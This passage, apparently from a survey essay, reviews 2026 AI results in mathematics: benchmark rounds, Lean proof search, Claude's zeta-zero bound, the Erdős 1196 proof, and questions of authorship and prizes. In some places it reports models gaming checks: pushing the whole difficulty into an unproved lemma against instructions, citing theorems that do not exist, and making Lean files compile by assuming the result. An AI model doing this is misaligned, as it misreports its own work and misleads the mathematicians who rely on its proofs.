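| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 submitted | $3,186 |
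| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Every system except ChatGPT is a harness, a program that calls one or more models many times and checks the results. ProofCouncil lost one problem to errors on OpenAI's servers, and timeouts seem to have corrupted part of the Princeton run.

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people who worked on the UCLA system, notes that this total combines four systems' results and is not a 70% score for any one of them. *Scientific American* gave the round a "C–" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). *Nature* described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

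The best evidence for machine discovery in this round is ProofCouncil's proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation, in which a quantity spread along a line gets an infinitely sharp push wherever it equals zero. The contributors had taken four to five weeks to prove that this system cannot have more than one long-run statistical state. ProofCouncil proved it by a different route for $313 and got a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. No person had contact with the program while it worked, so the decisive idea first appeared in a model's output.

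By contrast, the systems relied on an expert's work to answer a question about Möbius bands. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had solved a famous problem about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he set a variant that could not be solved just by quoting his published theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof, and the decisive idea in the part they copied was his. ProofCouncil followed parts of the proof line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing him. Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own, but none of the systems produced one.

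Ten problems are too few to rank systems whose scores are close. A system with a 60% chance on every problem would score from four to eight about 90% of the time. The difference in cost is much clearer, since the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and had the same number of answers passed. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the team behind that harness, reports solving six of nine problems at a cost of about $350 per problem attempted, compared with four of nine at $12 per attempt for the single prompt.

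### The October round

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) kept nearly the same rules but used new problems, with proofs of up to twelve pages. Correctness scores now ran from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing got 0. The scoring matters to the people who have to read the answers, because if a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit only when it thinks it is more likely right than wrong.

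ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Astra's run, which used one prompt per problem, cost $36 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Eight months earlier, in February, Armstrong and his colleagues had found one prompt inadequate with weaker models.

But a harness does not always help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, which is built on Astra and a related model, solved only four problems. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five and solved three of the other five. Humanize, which runs on a model anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000.

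First Proof says ProofCouncil improved by two problems since June, which implies a June score of seven. The June report lists six, so the organizers may have counted the problem lost to server errors. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Citations were still weak, and referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

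### Searching for proofs with Lean

First Proof needs thirty specialists to read the answers, but a test that uses Lean can cover hundreds of problems because a program rejects failed proofs. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the first large test of this kind at Google DeepMind. It covered all 353 Erdős problems that already had a formal statement in a public collection, and 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

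Their basic agent alternates between generating and checking:

1. A person supplies a Lean file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and marks the parts that the agent may change.
2. The model thinks about the problem and writes a partial proof, leaving `sorry` wherever a step is missing.
3. Lean compiles the file. If it finds an error, the message goes back to the model, which tries again.
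4. If a session ends with gaps remaining, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.
5. The search ends when no `sorry` is left and a separate check confirms that the statement has not changed.

The full-featured agent can also send a missing step to AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system trained to prove theorems in Lean. In addition, it keeps a population of partial proofs. A cheaper model compares and rates them so that the search returns more often to the promising ones.

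The full agent settled Erdős problem 125, which had been open since 1996. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). Every number up to 61 is such a sum, but 62 and 63 are not. The question was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. An earlier plan had aimed to prove that they do. The model changed the answer to "False" and wrote a new sketch, and AlphaProof filled all but one of its gaps. The model called the remaining step "too monolithic" and split it into finding powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, as 243 and 256 do, and then showing that the sums thin out around those sizes. AlphaProof proved all the pieces.

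The full agent solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures. On the Erdős problems, it stopped if it had no proof after 3,000 sessions.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a sample of the failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other cases it left gaps that it described as known theorems, but those theorems did not exist. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did the same in the second First Proof round, when it cited a made-up theorem of Larry Guth's that was essentially the one Guth had asked it to prove. It took three expert referees to reject that answer, whereas Lean rejects a made-up theorem automatically.

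The team then reran the basic agent on the nine solved Erdős problems, with 100 attempts at each, and it solved all nine. It cost less than the full agent on most of them, but two to five times as much on the two hardest, including problem 125. AlphaProof by itself solved none, and neither did the basic agent with smaller models. So the general model seems to have mattered much more than the rest of the system. This comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it does not show how many of the 353 the basic agent would have solved on its own, or whether it would have solved any that the full agent missed.

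The quoted costs cover only successful searches. If each of the 344 failures had cost as much as a success, say $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. *h1* (2026), which tests a newer prover on six of the same problems, also counts only the cost of successful searches. All its attempts at problem 125 ran into time limits in Lean, so their cost isn't counted and the problem drops out of the comparison.

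### The same conjectures three months later

In August, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gave the same 492 OEIS conjectures to general models with a few simple tools. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $50. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. Google's more elaborate agent, using a model from February, had settled 9% at a similar cost per success. A Lean checker that is stricter about a few defective formal statements would lower Claude's total to 144.

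Claude's successes cost $10 each on average. The 345 failures mostly ran up to the limit, so counting them brings the cost to as much as $127 per solved conjecture.

With a spending limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures. Adamczewski found that the share solved rises by roughly ten percentage points each time spending grows tenfold, with no clear plateau. He also found that neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more sophisticated agent raised the scores. This conflicts with First Proof, where ProofCouncil did better than the models it calls. Perhaps a harness helps mainly by catching mistakes, which Lean already does.

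These problems are fairly obscure. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For nearly half, the encyclopedia lists no papers or links about the sequence. Many may have been open only because hardly anyone had tried them.

### What people still did

Nobody steered these systems while they worked, but people had made several decisions beforehand, and made others afterwards.

Choosing the problem is the first of these. A First Proof question comes with a guarantee that a short proof exists, which an open problem lacks. For the OEIS test, Google's researchers asked Gemini to pick, from 2,649 conjectures, 500 that were not famous and were good candidates for automated proof. That selection raises the success rate. Machines can also pose problems. One result in the Google study is a bound on graphs that a program called Graffiti conjectured in 1996, but people still chose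 to give it to the agent.

The second round of First Proof, like the first, covered only proofs because Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find good conjectures and definitions.

A formal statement can also be wrong in ways that only a person notices. In the Erdős run, the statements of problem 125 and one other problem first used "density" in an unintended sense. The agent solved both, and solved them again after people corrected the statements. In a separate case, it proved a version of one of Ben Green's open problems for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, people wrote the statement that it works, and the agent proved it.

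Sometimes people also have to decide what counts as solved. One question in the second First Proof round concerns independent random events, each with probability p, that carry weights adding up to 1. The total weight of the events that happen is p on average. For which p is the chance of reaching that average at least p, whatever the weights are? The inequality fails for p = 0.6, because with two equal weights both events have to happen, and the chance of that is only 0.36. The contributors had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3, but proving that may be as hard as proving a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for fractions such as 1/5 and 2/7. Neither the contributors' answer nor ProofCouncil's is complete, and a strict marker could have failed both, but the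 referees thought ProofCouncil's was new enough to pass.

Even a problem's "open" label needs checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions an Erdős problem that AI solved in January and that turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

### How a low success rate fits with real discovery

These success rates are 2.5% (9 of 353) and 8.9% (44 of 492), but results vary widely between tests. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Google's Aletheia, which writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, solved four open problems without help in a study of 700 Erdős problems.

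| System and list | Tried | Solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google's full Lean agent, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google's full Lean agent, OEIS | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS | 492 | 147 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5, sample of the OEIS list | 100 | 44 | 44% |
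| ProofCouncil, First Proof in October | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The models improved over these months, but the choice of problems matters at least as much. Problems in Bloom's catalogue have often defeated people who tried them, while somebody had already solved each First Proof question. Leech and colleagues contrast OpenAI's October rate with a 45% rate the company had announced earlier.

The 344 failures do not make the nine theorems less proved, and they have little bearing on where the ideas came from. A low success rate would count against the successes if they could be lucky guesses, as with yes-or-no questions, where flipping a coin gets about half right. But Lean accepts only a complete proof, and nobody writes one by chance. We judge people the same way. Jacob Tsimerman tried to disprove the unit-distance conjecture and failed, and nobody counts that failure against the theorems he has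 proved.

The failures matter more when a specialist, rather than a program, has to pick out the good proofs, because the specialist then earns some credit. They also matter for predicting what will happen next. A model working on a typical Erdős problem this spring would very probably have failed, so a mathematician who could tell in advance which few problems it would solve would have saved most of the money.

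It is not clear that mathematicians can predict which problems AI systems will solve. In the second First Proof round, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy set a question that came out of four to five months of their work, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Guth's question had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang had guessed that a strong system would have a 60 to 70% chance of finding the main construction for their problem and a 40 to 50% chance of verifying it, but all four systems failed.

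## Whether people without expertise can get such results

If specialists struggle to predict which problems a model can solve, someone with no mathematical training might do almost as well by asking. In the best-documented case, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, prompted an unreleased version of Claude that in August 2026 raised the proven lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic published Claude's paper, an account of the campaign and transcripts of the agents that had the main ideas, so readers can compare Sumner's prompts with Claude's responses.

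### What Sumner typed

The work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, according to Anthropic. In the first session Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, says this session produced a file of 106 ideas that had passed an initial test.

About ten days later Sumner told Claude to resume and to take "a big leap of faith" in its capabilities. Claude sorted the 106 ideas into restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, finite numerical checks, and near-tautologies. It told Sumner that none was a partial proof and that it could not fix this by "believing harder".

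Sumner continued, and Claude launched the first of about 60 agents. When Claude described a ladder of six steps, from side results up to the hypothesis itself, he replied, "Let's do all rungs now." That evening, after nearly everything had failed, he asked for "more ideas and directions", and the next day he wrote, "Push it to 2/3."

Anthropic's announcement says that Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model, which is nearly right. By Claude's account, he suggested the starting ideas for three early approaches. Two turned out to be impossible, and the third reproduced known results. He also took it as a sign of progress that the failed attempts all ran into the same obstacle, and Claude had to tell him that finding an obstacle is different from finding a way past it.

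His messages mostly kept Claude going when it was inclined to give up. OpenAI did something similar in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose loops that between them use every link exactly twice. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that the prompt let the model use up to 64 agents and told it to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. Anyone can copy that kind of prompt, since most of it, according to Andrew Sutherland of MIT, was "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort.

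### Where the idea appeared

Zeros off the critical line come in pairs, one on each side at the same height. Claude's proof uses a matrix (a square table of numbers) that can be computed either from the zeros in some range of heights or from the primes. Every such matrix has eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much it stretches space in certain directions. An eigenvalue is negative if the matrix also reverses that direction.

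1. Seen from the zeros, each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Each pair off the line also accounts for at most one, although it uses up two zeros.
2. Seen from the primes, the eigenvalues add up to about 100 and their squares to about 133. Any list of numbers with those totals has at least 100²/133 = 75 positive entries.
3. So the zeros on the line and the pairs off it must together number at least 75. With only 100 zeros available, there can be at most 25 pairs, which leaves at least 50 zeros on the line.

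The result, one half, already beat the record. A second agent then found a sharper inequality that treats the two kinds of zero separately and gives at least 4 × 100 − 2 × 100 − 133 = 67 zeros in every 100. Adjusting the functions used to build the matrix raised the figure to 67.2%. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) explains that Hugh Montgomery obtained the constant two thirds in 1973 for a related question by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The new argument does not need that assumption, but the paper shows that this kind of method cannot get much beyond 68%.

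Claude, acting as coordinator, wrote the first agent's instructions and launched it at 21:29 UTC on 3 August, 19 minutes after Sumner had asked for more ideas. Claude told the agent to count negative eigenvalues, because a limit on their number would also limit the number of zeros off the line. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), the agent had concluded by 22:18 that there were no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute, so the count gave no such limit. The idea of counting positive eigenvalues instead appeared in the agent's log at 23:48, when it wrote out the argument after about 37 minutes of almost no output.

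The agent could see only its instructions and the files they listed, so no person could have given it a hint during those hours. Claude wrote the instructions, which named the goal, a theorem about the share of zeros on the line, but recommended the wrong method. Similarly, at the next stage, Claude's instructions recommended one route to two thirds, and the second agent succeeded by another. Claude also named the two-thirds target before Sumner did. He had asked it to guess his next request, and three minutes before he wrote "Push it to 2/3", it guessed correctly and explained why that step was reasonable.

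The transcript is limited as evidence because it leaves out the model's private reasoning, including any from those 37 minutes, and because Anthropic published it with notes written by Claude. But it includes the agent's messages in full, apart from marked redactions, and they show wrong turns that a company might have removed to make the result look better.

### What mathematicians did with the result

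Sumner could not judge the result himself. Claude first responded to the claim of one half with "my prior is that it's wrong", and it sent the argument to three agents, each told to attack a different step. Even after the improvement to two thirds, one of the referees was at least 99% sure of the new inequality but only about 40% sure of the whole theorem. After ten rounds of checking, Claude told Sumner that further checking on its part would add nothing and that the paper needed a human number theorist.

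Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, at the same company, checked the argument and wrote a short version for experts. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, who had worked on the problem for decades, read the paper at short notice. The Lean version needed two standard theorems about matrices that Mathlib did not yet contain.

James Maynard of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the area had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one. He saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and exceptions could exist but be rare enough to make up 0% of them.

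The run shows that someone without expertise can get a new theorem from a model with almost no mathematical input. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary member of the public could do, because Sumner had an unreleased model and colleagues who could understand the answer.

### An amateur and Erdős problem 1196

Liam Price was 23, had not been to university, and sometimes pasted problems from Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems into ChatGPT to see what would happen. Bloom had made the list in 2023 to keep track of which problems had been solved, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he half expected nobody else to use it. In April 2026 Price tried number 1196 without knowing its history.

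The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. The set {2, 3} scores 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. In 2022, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford proved that the set of all primes has the maximum score, about 1.637. Erdős and two colleagues had conjectured in 1966 that if every number in a primitive set is very large, its score can be at most slightly above 1. The best proven upper bound for such sets had been about 1.399, also by Lichtman.

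Price used GPT-5.4 Pro, which anyone could pay for. A reader copied his prompt into pr337h4m's thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* on the discussion site Hacker News. The prompt told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of creative proof-writing, and asked for a complete proof or disproof. The only mathematics in it was the problem. The model thought for 80 minutes. It took another 30 to write the answer up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

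The proof's idea is clearest in the version that mathematicians later wrote. It starts with a large number n and divides it by a prime or prime power q that is a factor of n, chosen at random with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ is the von Mangoldt function. From 12, for example, the chain moves to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each. Repeating this step produces a chain in which every number divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from each chain. If a total amount of about 1 flows down from very large numbers in this way, the amount passing through a member a of the set is about 1/(a log a), which is what a adds to the score. The score therefore cannot be much more than 1.

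Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who later shortened the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Barreto saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened the proof.

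The answer does not seem to have been in the literature. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work on the subject, going back to Erdős's first paper in 1935, seems to have overlooked the method, which they also use to prove several other conjectures. They say that an "autonomous run" of the model produced the first proof of number 1196 and that a similar run settled another conjecture of Erdős and his two colleagues, while people wrote and reviewed the final proofs. Price and Tao are among the eight authors. Tao said experts had missed the method because everyone who tried the problem had "made a slight wrong turn at move one".

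In this case expertise may even have been a disadvantage in choosing an approach. An expert might have told the model to start with the usual first step, as everyone else had done, whereas Price had nothing to suggest. This is speculation, and an expert could equally well have typed the same prompt. Arb Research also used GPT-5.4 to generate several proofs of the same theorem, so the result was not a fluke of one conversation.

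Nobody knows how many problems Price tried for each one ChatGPT solved. He and Barreto had been giving it Erdős problems since late 2025, and Castelvecchi reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that some of their earlier solutions mostly reused known techniques. They routinely ask the model to find errors in its own proof and try again until it responds that the proof looks correct. This removes some mistakes, but Castelvecchi notes that models still miss many errors and flag some that do not exist.

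### Claims that fail

Most outsiders who take on famous problems with a chatbot get no results. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) is an unusually candid example. Its author had an AI agent run more than 200 research cycles on the hypothesis over six months, under a rule that it must not claim progress. By May the agent had made no progress, and the project's website reported this every day.

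Other people claim to have succeeded, and the four kinds of idea that Claude found among its own 106 surviving ideas are a good guide to what goes wrong in these claims.

- Numerical checks. *A Computational Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* constructs a mathematical object from the primes and treats computations with it as the proof. However well the numbers agree, a computation covers only finitely many zeros.
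- New words for the problem. *The Proof that Feels*, which a person wrote with an AI, describes primes as nodes in a field with resonances. A description like this might suggest a proof to someone, but it doesn't contain one.
- Assuming what is needed. An old idea associated with David Hilbert and George Pólya is that the zeros correspond to the eigenvalues of a self-adjoint operator, a kind of infinite matrix whose eigenvalues are always real numbers. If such an operator exists, the Riemann hypothesis follows in a few lines. A chatbot can write those lines perfectly and assume the operator along the way.

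The last kind of mistake can survive in Lean. This file compiles:

```
theorem my_proof (h : RiemannHypothesis) : RiemannHypothesis := h
```

A Lean theorem can take the Riemann hypothesis as a condition, `h`, and then conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The file contains no `sorry`, and the command that lists axioms shows only the standard three, because `h` is a condition of the theorem and not an axiom. This is easy to spot in one line, but in a project of 10,000 lines the condition could be an impressively named statement about operators, or it could sit inside a definition. The author may not know it is there, since a model told to make the file compile can do so by adding a condition.

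Other files prove a weaker statement, or a statement about a different function with the zeta function's name. Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement matches the claim, covers all of these cases. Comparator would reject the file above, because Mathlib's statement has no condition `h`.

Lauren Williams of Harvard told Castelvecchi that AI can produce something that looks convincing and takes a long time to refute. A mathematician who has read several such papers has good reason not to open the next one, which also hurts honest outsiders whose proofs are correct.

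### Four things a non-expert may lack

The successes and failures suggest four separate barriers, and a person can be missing any combination of them.

| Case | Model | Output or time | Who chose the line of attack | Who first established that it was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Public | One reply, 80 minutes | The model | Mathematicians, then Lean |
| Zeta-zero bound | Internal | 31 million tokens | The model | Mathematicians and Lean |
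| Navier–Stokes | Internal | 130 billion tokens | The model, with staff moving agents between problems | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Internal | Not disclosed | Mostly Alpöge | Lean |

Only one of the four results came from a model that the public could use. Quanta Magazine notes that the unit-distance counterexample and OpenAI's ten results of August also came from unreleased models. The public tends to get access within months rather than years. Astra was unreleased on 1 August, and by October it was taking part in First Proof, which is meant for publicly available models. But by the time a model is released, the companies have had the first try at the famous problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey that found 1,225 recent papers reporting AI help with proofs, lists access to proprietary models among mathematicians' concerns.

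The money needed for compute varied widely. Price needed only one reply, from a subscription that an AI researcher had given him. Sumner's run produced 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at an illustrative $50 per million, not counting the text the agents had to read. A determined hobbyist might be able to afford that. The Navier–Stokes run produced about 4,000 times as many tokens, which no hobbyist could pay for.

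Models now seem able to choose the line of attack themselves for short proofs, but this is less clear for longer ones. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how the mathematician Marc Lackenby used a research assistant of that name on an open question: whether every finite group has a description, made of generators and rules, in which deleting any rule makes the group infinite. Lackenby began as Price did, by typing in the problem. The system set one team of agents to prove the statement and another to disprove it. The second team found descriptions that fail the test, but realized that the same finite group might have other descriptions that pass, and stopped there. The answer turned out to be yes, and the paper calls the exchange between Lackenby and the system "crucial". People who built a tool for mathematicians have an interest in saying so, but the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis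 supports the same conclusion.

Sumner's run is the main evidence on the other side, because it was long and Claude made the choices. But he had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the theorem he got was a by-product. Accepting whatever a model finds takes much less judgement than seeking one particular theorem.

Lean helps people without expertise most in recognizing a correct result. Price needed Barreto to tell him what he had, and Sumner needed his colleagues, whereas OpenAI's staff could use Lean to confirm that the Navier–Stokes proof was valid. Lean can also help a little with finding an approach, because an agent can try other steps when Lean rejects some.

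Even for the last barrier, Lean only partly replaces an expert. It doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important. Someone who did not know that the record was 41.6% could have discarded the first agent's result of one half as a failed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In this case, Claude supplied that knowledge.

Getting a proof into Lean also takes money and time. The blogger at Grey Enlightenment, who spent $1,300 on his own result, expected the Lean version to take at least another month on his laptop, with each round of rewriting and compiling lasting 10 to 30 minutes. He found that the slow part was producing a file that Lean accepts, not checking it.

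### Repeating the famous results with public models

The most direct evidence about the first barrier would come from someone with an ordinary subscription repeating a famous result. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, and a success now would show little because the proof is public. Repeating the Navier–Stokes result would cost several million dollars, which most people can't afford.

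Some smaller results have been repeated. The agents in *Stellar Colosseum* used a public model to reach the main structure of the unit-distance proof, though they may have had information about which answer to look for. Arb Research's proofs of problem 1196 are another example. Both groups knew how to run these systems, so the repeats show what public models can do but very little about what untrained people can do with them.

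### An experiment that would isolate expertise

In every case so far, the expert and the non-expert also differed in the model they used, their budget or the problem they worked on. A fair test would keep all three the same and vary only the user's expertise.

1. Recruit four groups of prompters: specialists in the field of each problem, mathematicians from other fields, programmers who use AI agents every day but have no mathematical training, and a script that sends only messages such as "keep going". The programmers matter because Sumner's case may owe something to knowing how to run dozens of agents. The script shows what encouragement achieves with no person at all.
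2. Give everyone the same public model, the same tools and the same limit on tokens, with no internet access.
3. Use questions with unpublished proofs, as First Proof does, and put the statements into Lean beforehand. The answers can't then be in the training data, and no group gains by being better at spotting a wrong proof.
4. Assign the problems at random, and record every message.

If specialists succeed in 60% of attempts and programmers in 40%, the experiment needs about 95 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if many people try the same problem. At the roughly $190 per problem that ProofCouncil spent in October, four groups of 100 attempts would cost about $75,000, far less than OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

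A second round could show which kind of expertise matters. For a random half of the problems that the programmers failed to solve, a specialist would suggest a line of attack in a sentence or two. For the other half, a specialist would read the partial results and say only which ones look promising. If the suggestions help more, the programmers lacked an idea about where to start. If the comments help more, they lacked the ability to recognize progress, which Lean cannot provide because a promising partial result is not yet a proof.

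Anthropic could run a cheaper version on its own case. It could take the model Sumner used, block its access to anything published since, and restart the second session many times from the same file of 106 ideas. In half of the runs, a script would replace his messages with "keep going". Each run would use at most 31 million tokens, so a company could afford dozens. If the scripted runs found the one-half argument as often as the others, Sumner would deserve almost no credit for the idea, and neither would anyone else who sends encouragement. If they hardly ever found it, requests like the one for "more ideas and directions", which led Claude to launch the successful agent, would deserve more credit than they first seem to.

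## Who is given authorship, priority and prizes

Nobody has run these experiments, but prize committees, journals and universities already have to decide whose name goes on a proof, who was first, and who gets the money or the job.

### The Clay Institute's million dollars

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each for solving the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Its board approved the current *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* in September 2018, before language models could prove research theorems. Under these rules, the institute considers a solution only after it has appeared in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge announced it, the institute could not have considered it before 20 November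 2028. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, has said the award is undecided.

In its statement of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that its rules come from a time when formal verification was much less developed. It still considers their principles valid and values the "unhurried nature" of the process.

A Lean check could help with the publication condition. The institute may relax its requirements for a journal if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and few proofs have better evidence of correctness than this one. The solution would still have to meet the two-year and general acceptance conditions. The institute may judge acceptance by independent articles and books about the solution, conferences that discuss it, and awards it receives.

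According to the December statement, this acceptance "flows from understanding". In the past it usually did, because mathematicians accepted a proof after some of them had followed it. Many now accept the Riemann proof because Lean checked it, although hardly anyone can explain the central estimate. If the institute insists on "rigorous human understanding", as the statement suggests, it will be asking for more than the rules literally require.

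Perelman's prize for the Poincaré conjecture is the only precedent. He posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians published full accounts of it, and in 2010 the Clay Institute offered Perelman the whole prize. People may likewise write readable accounts of the Riemann proof, and the precedent suggests that they would not share the money.

The institute can pay one person, divide the money among several solvers "or their heirs", or pay nobody. Any person without certain close ties to the institute may be eligible. American law often counts companies as persons, so this wording may not exclude OpenAI, although it does exclude Claude. The mention of heirs suggests that whoever wrote the rules was thinking of human beings.

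The institute also promises to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it may include their author in the award. For the Riemann hypothesis, Stepanov is an obvious candidate. But Alpöge started from a proof that OpenAI's model had produced six weeks before, and if the institute thought that proof crucial, it would have to decide who the proof's author was.

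If the institute cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may award nothing. It can reconsider when new information appears, but only after another two years. Anthropic therefore has a practical reason to publish its records of the Riemann work early, since releasing them after a refusal would delay any award by at least two years.

OpenAI does not intend to seek the Navier–Stokes prize, according to TVP World, a Polish news channel that broadcasts in English. This commits the company to less than it seems, because the Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept direct submissions and monitors the literature itself. To avoid the prize, OpenAI would have to keep its proof out of journals or turn down the money, as Perelman did.

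The institute would still have to decide whether a proof that uses an outside force solves the problem, which Scientific American described as a quandary. The rules favour the problem as written, because the institute judges solutions by the official description. For most of the seven problems, the institute can give a small award for a counterexample that exploits a special case and leaves the real question open. Navier–Stokes is an exception, and an answer in either direction goes through the full evaluation.

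The provision on earlier insights would also allow an award to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Whether they qualify depends on how a committee interprets the word "crucially", and OpenAI's construction differs enough from theirs that the committee could reasonably decide they don't. The institute gives candidates no explanation and keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them.

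### Whose name goes on the paper

Mathematicians usually assume that the people listed as authors had the ideas. The bylines of 2026 do not follow any one convention.

| Result | Named author | The model's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Eight people | An "autonomous run" found the first proof |
| Zeta-zero bound | Claude | Found the proof and wrote the paper |
| Porous-medium blowup | Three people | Claude and Codex wrote most of the text under the authors' direction |
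| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | Found the proof, while staff moved agents and insights around |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, on a short statement with a Lean library | Worked out nearly all the details and supplied some of the ideas |

In two of these cases, the zeta-zero bound and Erdős problem 1196, a model had the decisive idea and specialists then rewrote the argument. Claude is the author of the zeta-zero paper, but no model is an author of the Erdős paper. This is probably because Anthropic published the first to show what its model could do, while eight mathematicians wrote the second as an ordinary paper that also proves other conjectures. A byline is therefore poor evidence of who had the idea, and readers have to check the text.

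Dahlgren asks in *The Leiden Declaration* who the author of the proof of problem 1196 is, given that the model, Liam Price and the experts all played a part. The paper's eight authors include both Price and the experts. Price supplied none of the proof's ideas, so his authorship credits him for causing it to exist.

Readers learn even less from a byline that names a company. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the Navier–Stokes paper lists OpenAI as its author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and models worked on it together. The byline does not identify those mathematicians.

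A Lean library without a conventional paper can make it hard to tell whose earlier work it uses. Lean can list every result that a theorem depends on, but not who first proved them. Alpöge's release leaves him little need to defend the proof's correctness, but readers have to use the code or other people's guides to work out whose theorems it reuses.

Most journals now seem to accept only human authors. A paper with Claude as its sole author could not appear in them, so it would not meet the usual publication requirement for a Clay prize.

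### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is mathematicians' most widely supported statement on authorship. It states that "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that nobody should give either to automated systems. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in autumn 2025 and was published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by the end of July.

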